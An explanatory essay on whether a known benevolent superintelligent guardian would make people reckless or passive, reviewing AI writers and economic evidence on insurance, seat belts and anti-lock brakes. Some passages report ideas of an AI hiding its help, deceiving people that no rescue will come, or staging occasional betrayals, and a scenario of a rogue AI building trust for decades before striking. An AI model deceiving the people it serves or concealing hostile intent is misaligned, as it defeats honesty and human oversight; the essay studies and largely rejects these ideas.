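# Risk compensation and moral hazard when people know that a protector stands behind them

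## The claim that a known guardian would make people reckless or passive

Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take less care, or more risk, when someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, a traveller might leave a camera on a café table because it is insured against theft. Risk compensation is the related tendency to behave less cautiously because an activity has become, or seems, safer, as when a cyclist puts on a helmet and then rides faster downhill. Researchers often report an offset, the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that changed behaviour cancels. If better brakes should prevent 100 crashes a year but prevent only 70 because drivers who trust them follow more closely, the offset is 30%. At 100% the measure has no net benefit, and above that it does harm.

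Some writers on artificial intelligence have a similar worry about a protector much larger than an insurer or a car maker. This protector, here called a guardian, is a benevolent superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, that prevents or repairs serious harm to people. A guardian is known if it helps in public and hidden if it protects people without their knowing.

### The argument in steps

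Put in order, the worry looks like this:

1. People learn that a guardian exists and will save them from serious harm.
2. Because they know this, they take more risks, or they stop trying.
3. Things turn out worse than if they had not known.
4. So a guardian that cares about people should hide, or hold back some of its help.

None of the writers discussed below defends all four steps, though several supply parts of the argument. The first step is that people believe the promise of rescue, since a promise nobody believes changes nothing. If everyone believed a false promise, it would change their behaviour as much as a true one until it failed.

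The second step predicts that people will become reckless or passive, and each prediction needs its own evidence. Recklessness means taking risks that one would decline without the protector, as when a laboratory skips a containment check because the guardian would catch an escaped virus. Passivity means giving up effort, vigilance or skill because the protector will provide, as when the same laboratory stops training anyone to handle an outbreak. A finding that drivers in safer cars drive faster would be weak evidence that people with a guaranteed income would leave their jobs, and a finding that those people keep working would not show that the drivers are careful. Passivity can even reduce recklessness, since people who have stopped trying things will also attempt few dangerous ones. Sometimes the two coincide. For example, a parent who stops watching the pool because a lifeguard is on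 duty has both given up effort and raised the danger. Extra risk-taking can show up in accident figures within months, while a lost skill may go unnoticed for as long as the protector works.

Showing that people change their behaviour does not complete the argument, because the third step is a comparison. Suppose a danger kills 1,000 people a year, and a guardian can prevent nine in ten of the deaths. If it hides and people behave as before, 100 die. If it is known and people expose themselves to the danger twice as often, 200 die. That is still far fewer than would die with no guardian, and the offset is only about 11% (100 lives lost out of an expected 900 saved). If the guardian instead held back, openly saving only half of those in danger to keep everyone careful, 500 would die even if nobody took any extra risks.

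Counting deaths also leaves out what people gain from the extra risks, some of which may be worth taking. A person who takes up mountaineering because rescue is dependable has gained something and may not be reckless. Knowing about the guardian is also useful in other ways, and people would lose those benefits if the guardian stayed hidden.

### What sort of guardian

How reckless or passive people could become depends on what the guardian does. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the alignment researcher Eric Neyman (2025) proposed an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a narrow role. It is named after the night-watchman state, an idea popularized by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a minimal government protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman's AI would do this job between countries. It would stop invasions, large-scale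 bioterrorism, and attempts to build a rival superintelligence that could overpower it. Nation-states would still handle one-off murders and other small crimes.

Under such a guardian, people would still need jobs and would still get hurt in everyday accidents such as falls from ladders. So any passivity or recklessness it caused would have to appear mainly in how governments, armies and public health agencies behave.

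Neyman's guardian also has to be known. The major powers would agree on its duties beforehand and verify that its builders had trained it to follow them. It works partly by deterrence. In Neyman's example, it sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and tells Russia that the attack will fail. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the guardian destroys the weapons without injuring anyone. A hidden guardian could not give this warning and would have to sabotage each invasion in secret. Hiding the guardian would therefore change what it can do, as well as what people know about it.

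Neyman does not ask whether protected countries would grow careless. A reader comes closest in a comment under the post, arguing that the possibility of war as a last resort shapes bargaining between states today, so a ban on war would change each side's options if bargaining fails. This reasoning can be extended to moral hazard, since a state that no neighbour can invade may provoke its neighbours more freely.

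The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier described a guardian with far broader duties. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he imagined a system as far above humans as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots. Besides blocking technologies that threatened its mission, it would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of goods such as food and housing. Within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. His 2012 journal article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, presented the nanny as a way to delay the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, either permanently or until people understood how to bring it about well.

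Goertzel answers more than a dozen objections in the 2011 piece, from the difficulty of the engineering to the complaint that the idea is odious, but none concerns recklessness or passivity. Yet passivity would badly hurt this plan. In Goertzel's metaphor, a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away, and the 200 years are meant to give humanity time to work on hard problems. People who let the nanny do their thinking would waste that time. Evidence about income without work is therefore much more relevant to the nanny than to the night watchman, which provides nobody with food or housing.

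*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve scenarios in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one of them, the "Protector God" is an AI that hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Under the "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society, and most people approve. The dictator also enforces strict rules, while the god intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny. Conn gives that feeling as the reason for the god's restraint and does not mention keeping people careful.

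### Writers who have voiced the worry

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could help openly by letting Fred look inside both boxes, help secretly by moving the diamond into box A, or let him open the empty box so that he chooses more carefully in future. Yudkowsky uses the story to define what Fred really wants and does not rank the options. But if the helper secretly moved the diamond, Fred would believe that he had guessed right and would have reason to trust his next guess more than he should. People whom a hidden guardian keeps rescuing might likewise conclude that the world is safe and grow careless without ever hearing of a protector.

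Yudkowsky's later essay *Free to Optimize* (2009) treats this worry most fully. It distinguishes two ways a strong helper can harm a weaker party. The help can be so thorough that a person's choices no longer affect the outcome, or people can believe that help is so reliable that it "takes off the psychological pressure to use your own strength". The second is a prediction of passivity, and the essay makes no similar prediction about risk-taking. Its evidence is thin. Yudkowsky observes that some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong, and gives a hundred-million-dollar trust fund as an example, but he adds that not every such child "shrivels".

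Since the second problem depends on what people believe, Yudkowsky considers having the helper pretend that no rescue will come and then rescue people anyway. He remarks that this approach did not work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank. A superintelligence might deceive people better, but Yudkowsky still rejects the lie because people want to actually steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do. He therefore rejects the argument's conclusion, although he comes nearer than other writers to its first half.

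The essay's other problem would remain even if the deception were perfect. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that forecasts that a man will earn $999,750 by his own efforts, wants him to have at least $1,000,000, and gives him $250. Although the gift is small, the man's work made no difference to his total, because the AI would have given him the whole million if it had foreseen that he would do nothing. Another AI gives him a flat $1,000,000 on top of what he earns, for a total of $1,999,750. This AI helps him more and takes less away from him, because every dollar he earns adds to his total. Yudkowsky uses the case to ask when people really determine their own futures, but it can also be read more simply as a case about incentives. A top-up to a fixed level rewards no effort below that level, while a flat grant leaves the reward for effort intact. How passive people become may therefore depend on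 the form of the help, whether or not they know who sends it.

Yudkowsky suggests a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough for people to plan around. Nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because gravity does not adjust to individual needs. This alternative is missing from the four-step argument. People could know about the protection and still have little reason to wait passively for a personal rescue.

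Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) draws on Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a society that superintelligent "Minds" hold together. Its citizens get what they want by asking a Mind, and they show little wish to become stronger. Yudkowsky mainly objects that the Minds have replaced humans as the main characters in humanity's story. Hiding the Minds from the citizens would not resolve this objection, because the Minds would still make the decisions that matter. The account describes no reckless behavior, and novels are weak evidence of how people would behave.

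In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a hostile AI could spend decades building trust and making itself indispensable to infrastructure, security and the economy. By the time it acted, people would have lost the capacity to resist. This forecast of passivity is plausible, but it rests on strategic reasoning rather than measurements. The passivity is fatal because the AI is hostile. The same dependence on a benevolent guardian would do harm only if the guardian broke down, left or changed. The scenario also does not support concealing a guardian's existence, since the AI in it succeeds by hiding its intentions.

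A milder form of this argument, found on forums about AI risk, is that present AI systems are so pleasant and dependable that people will give them more and more responsibility without checking their underlying values. One proposed cure, which its proponent does not expect any company to adopt, is an AI that occasionally betrays its users so that they stay on guard. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a related "false sense of security problem", in which work on AI safety persuades people that the risks are low, so they drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. In both cases the trust is mistaken, or at least unearned, and it is sensible to keep people suspicious of a protector that may fail them. But if the protector is trustworthy, staged betrayals do real harm to maintain vigilance that people will rarely need.

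### Paying for harm, softening it and preventing it

"Protection" covers different services, and they affect behaviour differently. When a cook is careless, an insurer pays for a new kitchen after a fire, a sprinkler confines a fire to the stove, and a cut-off switch turns the stove off before anything burns.

The insured cook still has reasons to be careful, because money can replace the cupboards but not the family photographs or the cook's life. With the sprinkler, a fire does less damage, so the cook gains less from watching the pan. As long as the switch works, carelessness doesn't lead to a fire, and a cook who wanders off may lose nothing. Wandering off is then more likely but also less harmful, so the change in behaviour alone doesn't show how much damage results. The formal model of care makes this exact.

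Most of the protectors that researchers have been able to study compensate people for harm or make it less severe. Deposit insurance repays savers after a bank fails, and a seat belt reduces injuries in a crash. The night watchman mainly prevents harm, while Goertzel's nanny would do some of all three. The difference matters most for bystanders. If a guardian only compensates a drunk driver for the wrecked car, the driver has less to lose and the pedestrian is in more danger than before. A guardian that stops the car protects them both, however much the driver has come to rely on it.

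## How protection changes the choice of care

Economists explain moral hazard with a small model. A person chooses a level of care, e, which costs c(e) in money, time or trouble. A loss of size L then happens with probability p(e), and more care makes it less likely. If a protector covers a share s of the loss, the person bears the rest, and so chooses the level of care that minimises

c(e) + (1 − s)p(e)L.

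Care benefits the person only by lowering the second term. As s grows, the same drop in risk saves the person less, and under full cover it saves nothing.

Suppose a kitchen fire does $1,000 of damage. The chance of a fire is 10% if the cook wanders off and 4% if the cook stays by the stove, but staying takes time that the cook values at $40. Staying cuts the expected damage from $100 to $40, so an uninsured cook gives up $40 to save $60, and stays. If an insurer pays a share s of the damage, the cook saves only $60 × (1 − s) by staying. This is less than $40 when s exceeds one third, so the cook wanders off.

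Under full cover, no cook stays by the stove. Fires then cost an average of $100 per cook, whereas fires and care together would have cost $80, so the lack of care wastes $20 per cook. The insurer has to charge a premium of at least $100 to cover the fires. Every cook would be better off if they all stayed by the stove and paid a $40 premium. But a cook who already has the policy gains nothing by staying, because one careful cook doesn't change the premium.

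People keep taking cheaper precautions at higher levels of cover. If staying cost the cook only $5, it would remain worthwhile until cover exceeded eleven twelfths. Light cover therefore leads people to drop only the precautions that were barely worth their cost, so little is lost.

Insurance that pays for half of the damage and a sprinkler that prevents half of it both reduce the cook's saving from staying by the stove to $30, so the cook leaves. With the insurance, fires still destroy $100 per cook on average, and the $20 of waste remains. With the sprinkler, they destroy $50, and leaving is the right choice because staying would cost $40 to save $30. The total cost of fires and care falls from $80 to $50 (ignoring the price of the sprinkler), although fire damage alone rises from $40 to $50. A researcher who counted only the damage would report an offset of 150%, even though the cook is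 $30 better off. If fires could spread next door, however, the cook would leave too readily, ignoring the neighbours' share of the risk.

### Why insurers cannot simply demand care

An insurer could avoid the waste by charging $40 for full cover to cooks who stay by the stove and $100 to everyone else. A cook would then give up $40 of time to save $60 on the premium. But the insurer sees the fire without seeing where the cook was, a problem economists call hidden action.

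*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) derives the best contract between a principal, such as an insurer or employer, and an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. If the principal could see the effort, the contract could penalise too little of it and otherwise share the risk ideally, but because the effort is hidden, the agent has to carry some extra risk as an incentive. In one example, a repairer's effort determines how long a machine will run on average. Under the best available contract, an owner who sees only how long the machine ran gets half as much effort as an owner who can see the effort itself.

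In accident insurance, the extra risk takes the form of a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. Holmstrom argues that care makes accidents less likely, so an accident is some evidence of carelessness. The best contract bases penalties on the strength of that evidence. If care affects only whether an accident happens and not how bad it is, a large fire is no stronger evidence of carelessness than a small one. An insurer that can spread its risks should then charge the same deductible for both and pay the rest.

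Partial cover keeps the cook by the stove only if the cook bears at least $667 of a $1,000 fire. With a $667 share, the cook's costs average $80, compared with $100 under full cover, but the cook still has a 4% chance of losing $667. If the cook would pay an extra $20 to avoid that risk, full cover is the better deal, even though it makes the cook careless.

Monitoring can improve on this. In *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979), Shavell analysed insurers that observe care and insurers that do not. Holmstrom proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. A smoke alarm that recorded only some of the cook's absences would still be useful, because the insurer could base part of the premium on the record and rely less on the deductible.

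### A protector who cannot refuse

Hidden action might not be a problem for a superintelligent guardian, because one like Goertzel's AI nanny, with its worldwide surveillance, would notice every unattended stove. But watching people changes their behaviour only if the watcher acts on what it sees, and a benevolent protector may be unwilling to do so. The economist James Buchanan described this difficulty in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted 2025).

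In the essay, a Samaritan decides whether to help someone in need, and the recipient decides whether to work. The illustrative payoffs below follow what Buchanan called the active form of the dilemma. Each cell lists the Samaritan's payoff first, then the recipient's.

| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

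The Samaritan prefers to help whether the recipient works (4 rather than 2) or not (3 rather than 1). The recipient knows this, so he compares only the two outcomes in which she helps. He does better by not working, which leaves her with 3 instead of 4. If she could commit to helping only if he worked, he would get 3 for working and 1 for not working, so he would work. Unless she can commit, he has no reason to believe a threat to withhold help, because once he is idle she would do worse by carrying it out.

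The Samaritan in this game sees exactly what the recipient does, so better surveillance would not change any number in the table. Governments facing a failing bank are often in the same position.

According to an article in the online economics publication ProMarket, Buchanan's answer was "strategic courage", meaning that the Samaritan accepts the pain of refusing now so that the recipient will work later. If the payoffs can be added up, she loses 2 by refusing an idle recipient once and gains 1 in each later round in which he works, so three such rounds would more than make up for the loss. Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" to do this, and he also looked to institutions such as small groups, whose members influence one another, and constitutional rules adopted unanimously.

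Strategic courage, the willingness to withhold help, suits a protector who guards against small, repeated losses. A recipient can learn from going hungry for a week, but when a guardian lets someone drown, at most the onlookers learn. The threat to withhold help also becomes less believable as the harm becomes more serious.

The table leaves out a milder option. A protector that can see carelessness could repair the kitchen and still charge the cook $41 for leaving the stove. This charge can be small because the cook pays it after every absence, whereas a deductible applies only after a fire and so has to be at least $667. A guardian that never let anyone come to serious harm could keep people careful in this way if it was willing to impose small penalties. Being unable to refuse a rescue is therefore a problem mainly for protectors that also cannot impose a charge.

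In *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, Dughera and Marciano built a formal version of the game and found that altruism alone does not produce the dilemma. The Samaritan must also dislike helping someone who makes no effort in return. If she cared only about the recipient's happiness, she would be content with his idleness. Buchanan's model therefore predicts that the recipient will be passive, but we cannot tell from its payoffs whether this is bad for him.

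### Patients use more care when it is cheaper

Researchers have tested the theory unusually well in health insurance, where they can use randomised experiments. Simple comparisons between insured and uninsured people are misleading. Finkelstein (2014), in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, points out that insured people have higher death rates. This is probably because people in poor health are keener to buy insurance, not because insurance causes deaths.

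Finkelstein also separates two behaviours that economists call moral hazard. Patients may use more medical care once they are ill, because it costs them less (ex post moral hazard), or they may do less to stay well, because someone else will pay the bills (ex ante moral hazard). Most health economists use the term to mean the first. The argument about a guardian depends much more on whether people stop looking after themselves.

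Extra use is well established. Between 1974 and 1981 the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, run by the US research organisation RAND, gave families at six sites health insurance for three to five years. It randomly assigned them to plans that differed in the share of each bill the family paid, from nothing ("free care") to 95%. Each family's yearly payments stopped at 5, 10 or 15% of its income, and never exceeded $1,000. Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2013), in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, reanalysed the records of 5,811 people in 1,985 families. The four simplest plans compare as follows, in 2011 dollars:

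| Share of bills the family paid | People with any medical spending in a year | Average spending per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (free care) | 93% | $2,170 |
| 25% | 85% | $1,522 |
| 50% | 83% | $1,635 |
| 95% | 76% | $1,325 |

People on the 95% plan spent 39% less than people with free care. The 50% plan does not fit the pattern, but it had few members, and Aron-Dine and colleagues found signs that they differed from members of the other plans at the start. The effect on hospital spending was small and mostly not statistically significant, perhaps because patients have less choice about serious illness. In an earlier analysis, *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care*, Manning, Newhouse and colleagues estimated a 31% gap in spending between free care and a catastrophic plan, which pays mainly for very large bills.

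A weakness of the experiment is that 37% of the people offered the 95% plan refused it or dropped out, against 12% for free care. If those who refused or left expected large bills, the comparison exaggerates the effect of price. But a lottery in Oregon also found that coverage increased the use of care. In 2008 the state had room for 10,000 more people in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor. About 90,000 signed up, and the state drew about 30,000 names at random and let those people apply. Finkelstein reports that Medicaid raised annual medical spending by about 25%, or $750 a person, and raised the chance of a hospital stay from about 7% to 9% over 16 months. Nearly all the extra stays began outside the emergency department, and patients have more choice about stays of that kind.

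Some of the extra care people use when they are insured is effective. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) reports that patients in the RAND experiment who had to pay cut back on effective and ineffective treatment about equally. In a given year, 28% of adults with free care had highly effective treatment for an acute condition, compared with 19% of those who paid a share. Paying didn't harm most people's health, but free care improved blood pressure among the poorest patients who began with hypertension, enough to lower the projected death rate of people with the condition by about 10%. *Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard* (Acquatella and Marone) likewise suggests that using too little care may be as serious a problem as using too much.

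### Patients mostly do not stop looking after themselves

There is much less evidence that insurance makes people neglect their health. In the RAND experiment, smoking and obesity were about as common among people who paid for their care as among people who got it free. Brook, Ware and Rogers (1983) studied 3,958 participants aged 14 to 61 and found that free care had no significant effect on eight measures of health and health habits for the average person. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a minimal influence. Keeler, Sloss and colleagues (1987), in *Effects of Cost Sharing on Physiological Health, Health Practices, and Worry*, also found no significant differences in nine health practices, though people who paid a share did better on weight, exercise and drinking, as the care model predicts, and worse on three kinds of cancer screening. Insurance makes screening cheaper,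 so it can encourage this kind of prevention even if it weakens the reward for other kinds.

These results are less decisive than they look, because the cap on payments protected every RAND family from very large bills. A smoker on the 95% plan who developed lung cancer would soon have reached the cap and paid nothing more that year, so the experiment compared well-protected people with slightly better-protected people. The Oregon lottery is the better test because most of its losers had no insurance, and Finkelstein found no change in smoking there either. But that result covers only the first year, and she notes that insured people see doctors more often, so medical advice to quit may have offset a real loss of caution.

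Studies of larger insurance schemes mostly give similar results. In *Ex-Ante Moral Hazard*, Costa-Font, Gyori and Juarez (2026) used the uneven spread of a public insurance scheme across Mexican municipalities in the 2000s. They found no average effect on weight and a fall in smoking of two percentage points. In *Health Insurance Protections and Ex Ante Moral Hazard in Risky Health Behaviors*, Yörük, Sabia and colleagues (2025) found little sign that US insurance protections encouraged risky behaviour, and some evidence that drinking and drunk driving declined.

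By contrast, *New Evidence on the Effect of Medical Insurance on the Obesity Risk* links membership of China's rural insurance scheme between 2004 and 2011 to unhealthier habits and more obesity. *Voluntary private health insurance, health-related behaviours and health outcomes* cites research by Dave and Kaestner that associates Medicare, the US public programme for older people, with less exercise and more smoking and drinking. Neither finding comes from a randomised experiment, so both deserve less weight than the Oregon and RAND results, but they are reason enough not to assume the effect is zero everywhere.

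The care model can explain why the effect is usually small. Like the cook's fire policy, health insurance replaces only money. Suppose an illness costs $1,000 in bills and causes pain that the patient would pay another $1,000 to avoid. With the risks from the kitchen example, a $40 precaution still spares a fully insured patient $60 worth of expected pain, so the patient takes it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because *Health insurance and ex ante moral hazard* (2009) notes that evidence of reduced care is more consistent in other kinds of insurance that involve harm to health, even though people bear the physical harm themselves there too.

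A guardian that cured every illness painlessly would take away the second $1,000 as well as the first. People's restraint under health insurance is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave under such a guardian. As in the sprinkler case, people whom the guardian reliably cured would lose much less by neglecting their health.

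## Safety devices and medical protection

Health insurance pays medical bills, but the patient still suffers the pain. Seat belts and vaccines reduce the bodily harm itself, so they are closer to the protection a guardian would give.

### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, and energy-absorbing steering columns. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) argued that engineers might have overstated how many lives these devices would save. Drivers speed to arrive sooner and to enjoy the drive, but speeding raises their chance of dying. A device that makes crashes more survivable reduces this added risk, so drivers can be expected to drive faster.

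To measure the net effect of the rules, Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without them. According to Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, he used US accident data from 1947 to 1972 and fitted a model to the years before regulation, relating death rates to drinking, the number of young drivers, speed, income, the cost of an accident and a time trend. He then projected the model forward. Actual death rates did not fall below the projection, as they should have if the rules were saving lives. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reports that his most confident conclusion was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, and accidents that damaged property became more common.

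That is an offset of about 100%, and the shift in who died makes the result worse than a full offset alone, because drivers got the extra speed while people outside the car bore much of the extra danger.

Critics soon attacked the model behind the projection. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. He also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones, and he built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily trends can mislead. Peltzman's reply appeared alongside, but the dispute continued. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected both the assumptions and the data, and argued that evidence Peltzman had not considered showed the standards were reducing deaths.

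Later economists applied Peltzman's approach to better data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and controlled for car weight, the number of trucks, and the share of driving on rural roads and limited-access highways. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman's result is weak support for a total offset because it disappeared when other economists added a few sensible variables, though Crandall and Graham's estimate is consistent with a partial one.

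The economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the study, defends it more modestly on Econlib. He notes that the theory predicts some offset but not its size. He also told Peltzman at the time that faster driving is a benefit because it saves time. Peltzman was asking whether the rules achieved their stated goal, not weighing all their costs and benefits.

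Official figures for lives saved cannot settle the dispute. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that its standards had prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. According to an earlier notice in the Federal Register (2015), the agency makes such estimates by starting with the deaths that occurred and using the known effectiveness of each device to calculate how many more people would have died without it.

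This method takes the number of crashes as given. Suppose 100 people a year would die without belts, and belts halve the risk of death in a crash. If belted drivers then have 50% more crashes, 75 people die. The agency would infer that 150 would have died without belts and credit the belts with saving 75 lives, when they had saved 25. Risk compensation therefore raises the official estimate of lives saved by devices that protect people in a crash.

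### A fixed target for risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman's. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk that they are willing to accept. They compare it with the risk they perceive and adjust their behaviour until the two match, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. In *Target Risk 2*, Wilde concludes that anti-lock brakes, airbags and seat-belt laws fail because they leave people's willingness to take risks unchanged. He argues that only a change in the target would help, so he recommends measures such as rewarding drivers who have not crashed.

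A simple formula shows how far apart the two claims are. It comes from Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans:

actual safety gain = (1 + f) × gain expected if nobody changes behaviour

Here f measures how road users respond. If f is −0.3, the offset is 30%. If f is positive, people become more careful and the measure works better than expected. Peltzman's theory predicts only that f is negative, while Wilde's predicts that in the long run f is −1 for every device that doesn't change people's target level of risk.

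For a device that halves the chance of dying in a crash, an f of −1 would require drivers to have twice as many serious crashes. They would also have to offset the benefit exactly if a device cut the risk by only a tenth. A single well-measured device with a lasting benefit is therefore evidence against Wilde's theory, but is compatible with Peltzman's. The claim would be even stranger for a guardian that prevented 99% of deaths, because people would have to put themselves in mortal danger a hundred times as often to return to the original death rate.

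Wilde's best-known example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, as drivers took great care in an unfamiliar situation, and then returned to their earlier level within about a year. The episode shows that people drive more cautiously when the road feels dangerous, but anyone who relaxes with practice would behave the same way, so it does not show that drivers aim for a fixed target level of risk. Vrolix also reports a basic objection from the road safety researcher Rune Elvik, that Wilde never explains how to measure the target. Without a measurement, a defender of the theory can explain any lasting fall in deaths by saying that the target moved.

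### Seat-belt laws

Laws that make people wear seat belts offer a better test of risk compensation than Peltzman's projection, because different places passed them at different times. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are especially informative because belts don't protect them. If more of them die after a law passes, drivers have probably become less careful.

Several early studies of seat belt laws found that car occupants became safer while more pedestrians and cyclists died. Britain's law took effect on 31 January 1983, and Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause. In the United States, Evans and Graham found about 8% fewer deaths among car occupants. But in states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another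 reason, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav used records of seat belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997 to show how easily a simple comparison can mislead. States where more people wore belts had more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which looks like risk compensation. But they also had more deaths among car occupants, which would mean that belts kill the people wearing them. It is more likely that people buckle up where driving is dangerous.

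To get around this, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Laws that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted, known as primary enforcement, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Weaker laws raised it by about 11. Each extra percentage point saved an estimated 136 lives a year across the country and had no significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. A smaller data set from 17 states also showed no significant effect on the number of accidents.

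In one version of the analysis, however, deaths outside cars rose by about 9% under primary enforcement, and Cohen and Einav could not explain why. Even if drivers' carelessness caused the whole increase, it would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved inside cars. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died each year in this period. The same version shows about 6% fewer occupant deaths, so roughly 2,100 occupants would be saved each year, compared with about 440 more deaths outside cars.

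Counting deaths outside cars would miss some recklessness, since a driver who speeds on an empty road endangers only the people in the car. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government expected. They attribute the gap to the government's measure of belt use, which relied on drivers in fatal crashes, though compensation could explain some of it.

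The main findings held up when Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced them, added data up to 2019 and used newer statistical methods. Primary enforcement reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, and most versions of the analysis showed no increase in deaths outside cars. The exceptions were mainly versions that gave more weight to populous states, which showed these deaths rising after a state moved from weak to primary enforcement.

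By contrast, Benedettini and Nicita (2011) found that Italian drivers wore belts more often under a licence system that took away points for each offence. The drivers did not become more careful in other respects, and deaths outside cars rose. Experiments suggest that the drivers who take more risks may be those whom a law forces to wear belts. On a Dutch motorway, drivers who normally went without a belt drove faster when researchers made them wear one, and a follow-up found that new wearers also tended to follow other cars more closely. But the Science Serving Society chapter cites a test-track study that found no change in speed, and it puts f for belts between −0.1 and 0.2, meaning that changes in behaviour reduce the benefit of belts by at most a tenth and may increase it.

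### Better brakes

Anti-lock brakes produced much clearer signs of compensation. They stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. A German researcher predicted from data on past crashes that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports Aschenbrenner and Biehl's test of this in Munich. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, since cautious drivers might otherwise have chosen the safer car. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference could easily have been chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced other road users to take sudden action.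 The offset in the number of crashes was therefore about 100%. The offset in harm was probably smaller, because the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented.

Taxi drivers in Oslo showed a similar response. Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the road to the airport for *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997). Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others. At 60 km/h, that is about ten metres closer. The researchers did not assign the cars at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Munich trial.

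In the long run, anti-lock brakes prevented more crashes than the Munich result suggests. In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, Kahane and Dang (2009) analysed US crashes from 1995 to 2007 and found that the brakes reduced crashes overall by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%, while fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals fell by 13%, the opposite of the shift Peltzman reported.

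Compensation may not explain the run-off-road crashes. Kahane and Dang found no convincing cause. The increase was about 28% in the early 1990s, when many drivers did not know how to use the new brakes and let up on the pedal. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among women and older men driving cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that some drivers may not be able to press the pedal hard enough. A device can prevent fewer crashes than predicted because people misuse it, and researchers who compare only predicted and actual crashes will attribute the shortfall to compensation.

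Some of the best evidence about single decisions comes from an experiment by Evans and Herman. Drivers waiting at a junction chose the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming car. When the researchers let the drivers' own car accelerate harder, it cleared the junction 0.50 seconds sooner, and drivers accepted a gap 0.37 seconds shorter. They gave up about three quarters of the extra safety margin.

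### Racing drivers and cyclists

Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to respond to better protection by driving faster. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied the American stock-car series NASCAR after it required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. Accidents on the track increased, and so did the risk to spectators and pit crews. Yet serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, according to a passage the Fraser Institute quotes. An earlier study by Sobel and Nesbit, described in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), also found more reckless driving but fewer injuries overall. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reports about 3,000 crashes in five years with no deaths in competition. At the rate on US highways, that many crashes would kill about 15 people.

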